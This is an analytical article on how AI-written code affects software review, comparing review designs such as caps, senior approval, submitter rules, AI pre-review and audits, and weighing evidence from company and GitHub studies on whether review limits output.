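AI-generated code tends to make software releases larger. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) describes a survey in which 32% of respondents saw their releases grow when they introduced AI-generated code, and 5% saw them shrink. LLVM, an open-source project whose tools turn source code into programs that computers can run, considered a size cap in an early draft of its AI policy. The draft limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, according to It's FOSS, a site that covers open-source software. The draft's author later moved away from the limit, so LLVM's experience can't show whether it would have worked.

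Capping unfinished work shortens the wait for review without reducing the team's output, as long as reviewers always have something to read. If reviewers finish 10 changes a day and developers and their agents submit 15, the queue grows by five a day. After 20 working days, 100 changes are waiting and a new one takes ten days to reach a reviewer. A cap of 20 waiting changes would hold the delay at two days, and the team would still finish 10 changes a day. But the cap leaves coding agents idle, which managers who have paid for them may find hard to accept.

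Reviewers feel less pressure to skim when the queue is shorter, and a developer who can't submit anything new has a reason to help review what is already waiting. But people get around a size limit by splitting one change into many pieces that make sense only together, and they get around a limit on the number of changes by combining several into one. A team that uses either limit probably needs both, plus someone to check how the pieces fit together.

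### Senior approval

A senior-approval rule requires an experienced person to approve AI-assisted work before release. It suits cases where the usual reviewer lacks the knowledge to spot errors.

Review falls on the people with the least time to spare. Suppose a senior engineer approves the work of six colleagues who each produce four AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes each, the 24 changes take six hours to review. If she has only two hours, she can spend five minutes on each, and her approval means little. If only the quarter of changes that affect critical systems need her approval, she can review those properly in 90 minutes.

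Amazon is the best-known example, although the company denies adopting such a rule. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both this claim and Amazon's denial. In its own statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false, and says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

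Amazon has confirmed that it added a different rule after a December 2025 incident in its cloud business. The rule is "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. Amazon attributes the incident to misconfigured permissions, not AI. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

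NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, also describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems on Amazon's shopping site, during which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deployment. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a CNBC report that a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. These reports can be consistent with Amazon's denial if the checks depend on which system an engineer is changing and not on whether she used AI.

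It is also better to base the review rule on which system a change affects than on whether AI wrote the code. In the one outage that Amazon connects with an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Nobody would have labelled the change as AI-written, so a rule for AI-written code would not have covered it. A rule requiring two reviews for changes to critical systems would have applied regardless of where the engineer got the idea.

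The newsletter Last Week in AWS objects that mandatory review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. Roytburg puts the cuts at roughly 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. Many of the people laid off in October were middle managers, so the number of qualified reviewers may have fallen by less than the total suggests. Nobody has published figures on that or on whether the extra reviews prevented any outages.

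### Making the submitter read first

Open-source projects can't assign senior staff to every contribution. Most of their contributors are outsiders, and a few maintainers, often volunteers, decide what to accept. Writing a contribution used to take effort, which discouraged people from sending in careless work. With AI, someone can spend a few minutes producing a change that takes a maintainer an hour to review.

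LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that accompanied its new policy, reports that the project saw more nuisance contributions written with AI during 2025. LLVM responded with a "human in the loop" rule, under which contributors may use any tool but must read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to look at it. They are always the authors and are fully accountable. They should be able to answer questions about the work and be confident enough in it to think that reviewing it is a good use of scarce maintainer time. The policy advises newcomers to start with contributions small enough to understand fully, which replaces the 150-line limit with a matter of judgment.

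LLVM also requires contributors to name the AI tool they used, as It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* reports. *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban* (Smith, 2026) reports that Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of the Linux operating system, rejected a ban on AI and kept disclosure voluntary, while holding contributors responsible for reviewing and testing what they submit. Compulsory disclosure lets maintainers give AI-assisted changes more scrutiny, but it relies on contributors' honesty, and the extra scrutiny gives them a reason not to disclose AI use.

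These rules may save no time overall. Suppose 20 people each spend 30 minutes reading their own AI-written changes, and half of them then decide not to submit. Together they spend ten hours, and the maintainers avoid ten one-hour reviews. The project still gains, because it is short of maintainers.

The rule fails when contributors claim to have read something they haven't. A maintainer can ask questions and close the request if the answers are poor, but that uses some of the time the rule was meant to protect. Enforcement is easiest when the project can ignore people. A manager can't ignore an employee, though she can send work back unread if it comes without an explanation. LLVM's policy explains why the project wanted the rule, but it doesn't show whether nuisance contributions have since declined.

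### Automated review before a person looks

Another AI system can review the work before a person does. In software, a developer or coding agent opens a pull request, and within minutes an AI reviewer comments on possible faults. The author fixes or dismisses them, and then a person reviews what remains. Jarmak recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it, so a formatting tool should catch bad formatting and a test should catch a wrong calculation before an AI or a person looks at the work.

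Some companies also use AI reviewers to enforce their own rules. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, turned its written engineering standards into checks that an AI applies throughout development.

The benefit of having an AI review changes first depends on how many of the remaining faults the human reviewer finds. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes are faulty and a person working alone finds 80% of the faults, so four escape. If an AI reviews first and gets 12 of the faulty changes fixed, eight remain. If the person still finds 80%, 1.6 faults escape. If she relaxes because the AI has already checked, and finds 40%, then 4.8 escape. More faults escape than without the AI whenever she finds less than half of those that remain. The remaining faults are probably also harder to find,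 so her rate may fall even if she tries just as hard.

In this example she still reads all 100 changes, so she saves time only on writing up faults and rechecking repaired changes. To save more, she would have to skip some changes, using the automated review as a risk score, with the same danger that bad changes score well and get skipped.

LeadDev's survey suggests that the savings so far are small. 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in the previous year's report. Reviews took longer with AI for 29%, less time for 24%, and about the same for 47%. These are respondents' impressions, and they combine the effects of getting help from AI reviewers and having more AI-written code to read. Among those who still had a person review every line of AI code, 38% spent more time on review than before.

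Jellyfish, which sells tools for measuring software teams, reports a much more favourable result from its own engineers. In June 2025 it turned on an AI reviewer called Bugbot for 18 of them and compared the 43 working days before with the 43 after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer | 11.4 | 23.9 |
| Pull requests where a reviewer asked for changes | 4.9% | 3.0% |
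| Reported bugs per developer | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Following the same people avoids comparing keen users with reluctant ones, but nobody worked without Bugbot during the second period. Other AI tools may have improved over the summer, or the engineers may have moved to different work. A fall in requested changes could mean that the code got better or that reviewers read it less carefully.

The doubling may also reflect smaller pull requests. Jellyfish presents an 82% drop in their average size, from 1,481 lines to 268, as a change in how developers worked. But the same two numbers appear in its later comparison of the 18 users with 54 colleagues who didn't use Bugbot, so they may describe a difference between the two groups rather than a change over time. In that comparison, from early 2026, users opened 38.2 pull requests each and non-users 18.4. At those average sizes, that is roughly 10,000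 lines per user and 27,000 per non-user. A few enormous pull requests could inflate the second figure, and lines of code are a poor measure of output, but these numbers don't show that Bugbot users got twice as much done.

Jellyfish acknowledges that the two groups in the later comparison may have differed from the start. The comparison also found that users' pull requests took longer from start to finish, with a median of 17.8 hours compared with 5.5. Jellyfish attributes this to human reviewers having more pull requests to review. The AI reviewer's first comments arrived in about 12 minutes, and if Jellyfish is right, the pull requests then waited for a person.

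### Random audits

An organisation that reviews only part of its work needs a way to learn what it misses. One way is a random audit, in which a reviewer thoroughly checks a small sample chosen regardless of risk.

Audits take little time but offer weak protection. Checking 5% of 200 reports a week means ten full checks, which take four hours and catch at best one bad report in twenty. Audits are also slow to reveal a problem. If 3% of the reports are bad, a week's ten audits have about a 26% chance of finding at least one of them, and it takes ten weeks of auditing to raise that chance to 95%.

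Audits are mainly useful for testing workflows that use a risk score to choose what people review. In the MASAI trial, the two-year follow-up served this purpose unusually well because it revealed cancers that screening had missed, regardless of the score the AI had given them. Few offices have anything like a cancer registry to show them what they missed. If they audit only the items that a risk score has flagged, they will never learn how many errors the score misses, so they also have to audit some low-risk items.

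Audits can also check whether the reviewer did her work, instead of whether the AI's output was right. An auditor could ask to see her working on one report in twenty and penalise her if she has none. Like the reward for catching planted errors, this penalty wouldn't have to grow as the AI improved. The penalty works only if the working is hard to fake, and a harsh penalty would soon make reviewers focus on paperwork.

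### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Human time saved | Errors risked | Safe only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on size or unfinished work | None on reading, but less waiting | Faults that appear only when the pieces come together | Somebody checks the whole, and people can't evade the cap by splitting or combining work |
| Sorting cases by an AI's risk score | 44% of readings in MASAI | Bad items with low scores | The score picks out most of the errors, and somebody measures what gets through |
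| Sorting an AI's output by its own confidence | About half of the items in Ahuja's tests | Confident mistakes | The cut-off has held on fresh work of the same kind |
| Senior approval | None, and it uses the scarcest people | Hurried signatures | It covers few enough changes for a proper reading |
| Submitter must read first | Reviewers' time, at the submitter's expense | Work that its author only claims to have read | Reviewers can ask questions and refuse the work |
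| Automated review first | Time spent on faults that the AI catches | Faults that the AI misses and a relaxed reader passes | People keep reading almost as carefully as before |
| Random audit in place of full review | Nearly all of it | Almost every error outside the sample | Errors are cheap or easy to reverse |

Only sorting and audits let people leave work unread, so they offer the largest savings and depend most on good measurement. MASAI is the only one of these cases in which a randomised trial tracked the errors that got through. Submitter rules and senior approval have far weaker evidence, but they mainly add or move human attention, so a company that is wrong to adopt them is more likely to lose time than to release bad work.

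The designs can work together. The reviewer with 40 reports could spend 13 of her 15 full checks on those with the highest risk scores and the other two on random picks from the rest. Over four weeks she would audit 40 low-risk reports. If 5% of the low-risk reports were bad, she would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one, which would show that the score was missing errors. If only 2% were bad, her chance would be about 54%, so finding none in a month would be weak evidence that the unread reports were safe.

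## What human review does to a company's total output

When one reviewer falls behind, her colleagues have to wait for her to review their work. Across a company, these delays can offset much of the time that AI saves elsewhere.

Suppose a senior engineer reviews every code change her team submits. She has eight hours a day, and a review takes one hour on average, though some take much longer. Changes arrive at random times. A standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before she opens a change.

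| Changes submitted per day | Share of her day spent reviewing | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1 |
| 6 | 75% | 3 |
| 7.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 7.8 | 97.5% | 39 |
| 8 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

If the team used to submit six changes a day and coding agents raise that to 7.2, the reviewer can still review them all. The team finishes 20% more work, but the average wait for review triples. At 7.8 changes a day, the average wait is almost five working days. If agents double submissions to 12 a day, she can review only eight, so finished work rises by a third while submissions rise by 100%, a pass-through of one-third.

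A team can finish more work every month even when approvals take days longer, so a long wait doesn't prove that a company is losing output. The company starts losing output when its reviewers have no time left for more reviews.

A company can respond by moving people from writing to reviewing. For example, a team with 60 working hours a day finishes 12 changes if each takes four hours to write and one to review. That uses 48 hours for writing and 12 for review. If AI halves the writing time but nobody changes jobs, the team still finishes 12. If people move freely between the two jobs, it finishes 20. If AI-written changes also take 50% longer to review, it finishes about 17. Even if writing took no time, the team could review only 40 such changes in 60 hours, so the single-task ceiling also applies to a whole team.

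### When missed errors rejoin the queue

The engineer in this example catches every fault. In practice, reviewers miss some, and repairing those faults later takes up hours needed for new reviews. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team in which the same people do both the reviews and the repairs.

In the main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing the draft. In 15% of cases an error gets past review, and fixing it takes about two hours and 20 minutes on average. The average AI-assisted task therefore takes 51 minutes of human time, nine minutes less than by hand.

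The saving doesn't always shorten the queue. Waiting time depends on how much the tasks vary as well as on their average length, because a task that needs almost three hours delays everything behind it. Their formula gives these average waits for a team that can do one hour of work per hour:

| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait when people work by hand | Wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
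| 0.7 | 77 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes |

AI lengthens the wait when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Above that rate, the team is so close to its limit that saving nine minutes per task shortens the wait by more than the occasional long repair lengthens it.

These waits exclude the time people spend on the task itself, which is shorter with AI. With that time included, the AI route is never much more than a minute slower on average, and at 0.7 tasks per hour it is slightly faster. The example suggests that AI can save time on each task without speeding up delivery, more than it suggests that AI causes serious delays. The numbers are invented, and a higher error rate or longer repairs would make the AI route slower.

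When a team has more work than it can handle, its output depends on the total human time per task, including review and expected repairs. If 10% more tasks arrive than the team could do by hand, it has to send at least 61% of all tasks through the AI to keep up. If the excess is more than about 18%, the queue keeps growing even when the AI drafts every task.

Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer choose how carefully to check. As in Lijo's model, she stops when the remaining risk falls to a threshold. But in their model, each minute she spends on a draft also delays the other tasks in the queue, so the threshold rises when she is busy. In one example, risky drafts become more common, and the extra work raises the threshold from an 11% chance of error to 33%. She then checks least carefully when the drafts are worst, which is sensible given the tasks waiting.

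### How far extra code travels on GitHub

GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, records several of the stages between writing code and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used these records to follow more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who was active on the same date a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because some of them were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

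The study covers autocomplete and two generations of coding agents. Developers supervise the earlier agents throughout a task, while the newer ones work independently and return a finished pull request. The table shows the average change in a developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
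| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Adding the three columns gives cumulative increases of about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. If releases are the finished output, the percentage increase in output was only about a sixth of the increase in commits.

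That comparison slightly exaggerates the loss. The 30% rise in releases includes no contribution from agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 145% and releases by 30%, so releases grew about a fifth as much as commits.

The percentages also don't translate directly into a company's total. They are averages of each developer's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 50 to 100. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, who produce most of the code. The figure for releases comes from a much smaller group, because only about 12% of the people who adopted agents had published a release in the weeks before.

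Some of the rise may also reflect busy periods, when people are more likely to try new tools. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after people started using the other, which packages software to run on any machine. Even if busy periods caused all of that increase, most of the 109% rise for supervised agents would remain.

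The evidence that human review causes the drop between stages is weaker. The study covers public projects, some of which presumably have a single developer and no separate reviewer, and it doesn't measure how long review takes. Counting releases may also miss some of the additional output, because a release with three times as many changes still counts as one, and LeadDev's survey suggested that AI-generated code tends to make releases larger.

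### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and the human effort of making it more complete. A pull request, for example, needs both code and someone to assemble and check it.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Engines and car bodies have an elasticity of zero, because a factory with 100 bodies can't make more than 100 cars however many engines it buys. Two brands of the same fuel have a very high elasticity. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for code and human effort, which is much closer to that of engines and car bodies.

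With that elasticity, if AI multiplies the first input by A and human effort stays the same, output is multiplied by

(w × A^(−3) + 1 − w)^(−1/3),

where w is the weight on the input that AI increases. A weight of 0.5 means that a small rise of 1% in that input raises output by about 0.5%. For larger increases the effect runs out quickly:

| AI multiplies its input by | Rise in output, equal weights | Rise in output, weight of 0.75 |
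|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 59% |
| Any amount, without limit | 26% | 59% |

With equal weights, doubling the code yields most of the possible gain in output. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and a million times as much raises it no further, because the same people still have to turn the code into working software.

The 26% figure illustrates the formula and isn't an estimate for software. The weight that best fits the data is 0.75, which allows a gain of up to 59% at a single stage. But code passes through five more stages before release, and each reduces the gain. Under the fitted model, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete, which multiplied lines of code by about 3.3, already raised releases by about 10%.

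Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which is above the model's upper limit for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to help at later stages, such as summarising a change for the reviewer. If they are right, a modest improvement in reviewing or releasing software can raise final output more than a huge improvement in writing code.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting two numbers to five points, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. They also assume that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, which can change the result. The team with 60 hours a day gained nothing from faster writing while everybody kept the same job, but finished two-thirds more when people could move to review. Companies can also move people to review, and internal data suggest that they do.

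### What happened inside software companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records that companies share with Jellyfish, the firm that compared its own engineers before and after they got an AI reviewer. The records cover code, calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list planned work as "issues". A team marks an issue as resolved once customers are using the new code, so resolved issues are closer to finished output than pull requests are.

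The companies adopted AI tools at different times, which makes a comparison possible. If one company starts using agents in March and another in September, the second gives an idea of how the first would have done over the summer without them. This works only if the two would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a company is growing. A company that adopts agents because it is about to launch a large project would still distort the result.

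Two versions of the study give different results. The August 2026 version reports that agents increased the amount of code by 30% with no significant increase in finished work. A revised version followed on 14 November. All the November figures here come from Woodruff's (2026) newsletter article *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode from Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same number of firms and developers.

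| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November version, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the study | 718 | 655 |
| Period covered | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | Up 30% | Up 44% |
| Pull requests | Up 23% | Up 35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | Up 13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | Up 56.1% |

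In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. Their November estimate of 13.7% exceeds that limit. The November version covers fewer firms but adds five months of data from a period when agents were improving, and either change could have changed the result. The two versions share much of their data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Both imply that most of the extra code didn't lead to extra finished work. In the November version, the pass-through from lines of code to resolved issues is about 31%.

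For the August version, Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had become larger, which would mean that the same number of issues contained more work. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. They also found no significant change in employment. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a company's total staff, but they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in its engineers.

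In the November version, Woodruff reports that engineers' coding labour fell by 22.7% and their review labour rose by 43.4%. If the total of the two stayed the same, review went from about a third of that labour to about half, which is a large change in the engineers' work even if their number hardly changed.

Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they had begun. Part of that extra review time was presumably spent waiting for an author to answer comments or fix the code. Otherwise, with 35.7% more pull requests and 58.5% more working time spent on each, review labour would have more than doubled.

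This differs from what one would expect from Bartolucci and Vivo's model. Reviewers were busier, but comments per change rose by 38.6%, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but he withdrew the claim after reading the new version. He cautions that companies that pay to measure their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and that the study counts bug reports but not outages.

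### Why finished work rose so little

Chen and Stratton conclude that review is the bottleneck. Their data clearly show that review took longer after companies adopted agents. How much more those companies would have finished with faster review is harder to establish, because long waits don't necessarily reduce output and review can take longer for several reasons.

Review may take longer because the drafts are worse. In the August version, reviewers sent back a larger share of changes and wrote more comments. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about that version, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed the same. If that is right, the increase wasn't simply due to larger changes. Woodruff similarly attributes the gap between code written and work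 finished in the November results to reviewers catching mistakes, which would mean that part of the lost output was not worth having.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code from five agents with human code in popular public projects, and finds that the agents' pull requests needed no more follow-up work per line. But the comparison starts after pull requests are merged, when reviewers have already had a chance to fix or reject the bad ones. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the agents wrote sound drafts or reviewers caught the poor ones. Results varied widely between agents. Compared with human code, the odds that someone later undid a change were half as high for the best agent and about 30% higher for the worst.

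More drafts would lengthen the queue even if each draft were as good as before. In the senior engineer example, going from six changes a day to about 6.6 would raise the average wait by 60%. Volume alone could therefore explain the longer waits, but not why reviewers leave more comments on each change. AI reviewers might have written some of the extra comments, since 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, but Woodruff reports that people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

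Stricter rules could also slow approval, whatever the quality of the draft. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer said their company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Pipeline Mag describes a junior engineer on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague looked at them about once a week. More reviewers wouldn't help that project unless the company also let them approve changes. A single interview can't show how common such rules are, but some of the delay may come from decisions that managers could reverse.

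Reviewers who know the code are also hard to add. According to Woodruff, somebody already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A new employee can start producing code with an agent on the first day, but may need months to learn to judge whether a change fits the rest of the system. Interviewed in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggests moving staff towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. He expects AI to clear bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, so review that requires knowing the code would be among the last bottlenecks it clears.

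Some of the lost output may have nothing to do with review. Farrag puts writing and testing at roughly 25% to 35% of software development work. The rest is review, debugging, meetings, documentation and working out what users need. If writing and testing took no time and everything else stayed the same, output would rise by only about 33% to 54%. Faster review would shorten one part of the remaining work.

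Problems can also arise when a team combines its changes. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, analysed 28 million runs. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that activity rose by 59%, while activity on the main shared copy of the code fell by 7% for the median team. The two figures may summarise teams differently, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. But just 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. This suggests that a good deal of new code stalls before release, since a failed build needs repair even if a reviewer has approved the change.

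Demand could also limit output. A team that resolves every issue on its list can't resolve more until somebody adds new ones, however fast it codes and reviews. The app stores offer some evidence that more software doesn't mean more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the three stores where they could measure it. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not find them. A company that sells to consumers could therefore review its code twice as fast and earn little more. The app stores don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may be different.

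The evidence suggests that review takes longer because of a mixture of worse drafts and higher volume. It is much weaker on how much of the missing output review explains, and practitioners disagree about this. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on a sample of blog posts and Reddit threads in which people dispute whether review is the bottleneck, and proposes that the effect of agents depends on a team's expertise and how it organises review. Those are opinions, but a company could test the question directly by giving some teams, chosen at random, more hours from reviewers who know their code. If those teams finish more work than the others, review was holding them back, but if only their review queues shrink, the limit is somewhere else.

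### What slow review could cost by 2031

A simulation in the November version gives the most direct estimate of the output companies lose if review doesn't speed up. Woodruff reports that if review continues at its current pace, simulated software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Companies in the first scenario would produce about 36% as much as in the second.

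The lower figure, a rise of 57.8%, is well within what the arithmetic allows. If review already takes about half of the time spent on coding and review combined, and gets no faster, even instant coding could at most double output. Doubling would also require everyone who now writes code to review it equally well, and most reviews depend on people who know the code.

The higher figure depends on much stronger assumptions. Coding has to keep getting faster for five years, although the data behind the model end in August 2026 and cover only the early period of agents. Review has to speed up at the same rate while still catching as many errors. Other stages, such as deciding what to build and releasing it, can't become the new bottleneck. For the extra output to be worth anything, customers also need a use for about 4.4 times as much software. If any of these assumptions fails, the gain from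 faster review is smaller than the gap between the two scenarios.

But the simulation would understate the possible gain if AI began to produce drafts that needed much less review. A change with fewer faults takes less time to review and is less likely to need another review, so better drafts can ease the bottleneck even if reviewers don't read faster.

Code still goes through review in both scenarios, so the 341.4% also doesn't measure what a company would gain by dropping review. Woodruff worries that executives will overlook this. A company can speed up approval with smaller changes and better tests, or it can let more code through automatically and set targets for how quickly people approve the rest. Both approaches shorten the measured time to approval, and the difference between them may take months to appear. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) set out to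 double its output, and human review there became thinner.

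## A company that doubled output while human review thinned

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines how work there changed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, set no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools.

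The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI. Suppose she went from 20 pull requests a month to 30, a 1.5-fold increase, while colleagues whose AI use didn't change over the same months went from 20 to 24, a 1.2-fold increase. Something other than a change in AI use raised the colleagues' output, so the researchers would divide 1.5 by 1.2 and attribute a 1.25-fold increase to AI.

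By this method, output jumps about 12% when a developer starts using AI and keeps growing as she uses it more. The researchers' main estimate is that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI multiplies output by 1.46 in total. The raw figure of 2.09 is higher because it includes whatever raised everybody's output in the same months. Dividing 2.09 by 1.46 puts that shared rise at very roughly 1.4 times.

Some of the shared rise may also be due to AI. New models became available to the whole company at once, and 36 of the 113 developers in the "never used AI" group had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. But 1.46 could be too high, because people with more work to get through may use AI more. When the researchers measured the gain as a single average step after adoption, the estimates ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the two lowest could be due to chance.

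The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured the value of the added code.

The estimate also includes any time developers saved because review became lighter. The researchers deliberately counted this as part of the benefit of adopting AI, so their results can't show how much of the gain would have remained if people had kept reviewing as before.

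### Where the extra pull requests went

The company's pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of developers who reviewed them rose only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Together, these shares and the rise in volume give a rough picture of how much reviewing people did.

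| Human review | Share at the start | Share at the end | For every 100 pull requests at the start | For the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests in total. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Human review thinned because it grew more slowly than the code, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

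AI reviewers made up for the drop in human review, going from about 19% of pull requests at the start to 84% at the end. This makes the silent approvals even harder to interpret, since some people may have relied on the AI reviewer instead of reading the change.

Once a person had begun reviewing them, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to finish than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The researchers think this reflects closer attention from reviewers more than extra repairs by authors. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically, so the measured delay is probably too small.

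At the worst point in 2025, one in ten pull requests took more than about 66 hours from start to finish. This figure then fell because more work bypassed careful review, which is how the company kept up. Among pull requests with a written human review, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied had mostly kept people reviewing, and their reviews became slower and heavier.

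### What the quality records can detect

The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly across the company and didn't rise among developers who adopted AI. If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, developers should have had to undo or repair more of them.

The researchers also checked whether authors soon had to fix their own work. In the week after merging an AI-written change, an author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But the author was also about five points more likely to open a new feature there. People who used AI were busier overall, and the difference that remained after accounting for this could easily be chance.

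This test would miss many repairs because it counts only fixes the original author makes within two weeks. It also doesn't check whether the fix touched the same files.

Another result makes the flat figures less reassuring. At April 2026 usage levels, AI had multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and pull requests overall by 1.8, which implies that fixes rose from about 14% of pull requests to about 20%. Developers may have been clearing old faults they previously had no time for, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. They conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, and caution that their measures don't capture incidents or poor maintainability.

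### The case that much of the review was dispensable

Half of the company's pull requests got a silent approval even before the order to double output. If many of those approvals involved little reading, the company lost less scrutiny than the fall in human review from 89% to 68% suggests. Reverts did not visibly rise when almost a third of pull requests went without human review, as we would expect if reviewers had rarely caught problems in them.

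Meta has tested this on a much larger scale by choosing which changes can skip human review. Its system, RADAR, applies fixed rules and a risk score, then has an AI reviewer read the change. A change that passes every check can be merged into the shared code before anyone has reviewed it. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed were undone a third as often as other changes and caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often.

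Much of that difference comes from choosing safe changes. Adams and colleagues say that the risk score might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that go on to cause incidents. The other 90% would then have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged changes, even if the same people reviewed both. The published rates also cover everything RADAR reviewed, including roughly 200,000 changes that it didn't merge. A footnote contains a better argument for skipping human review. Experts examined each incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

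AI reviewers can also find bugs that people miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source software, each with a human-confirmed bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its top five comments on each change. Overall it found 71.9%, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier.

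The paper compares this with 50% for people, but that number mainly reflects the benchmark's design, which used equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs they had missed. The more useful figure is 82.1%, the share that people and the AI would have found together. Removing the people would therefore have let through about one in five of the bugs they had caught.

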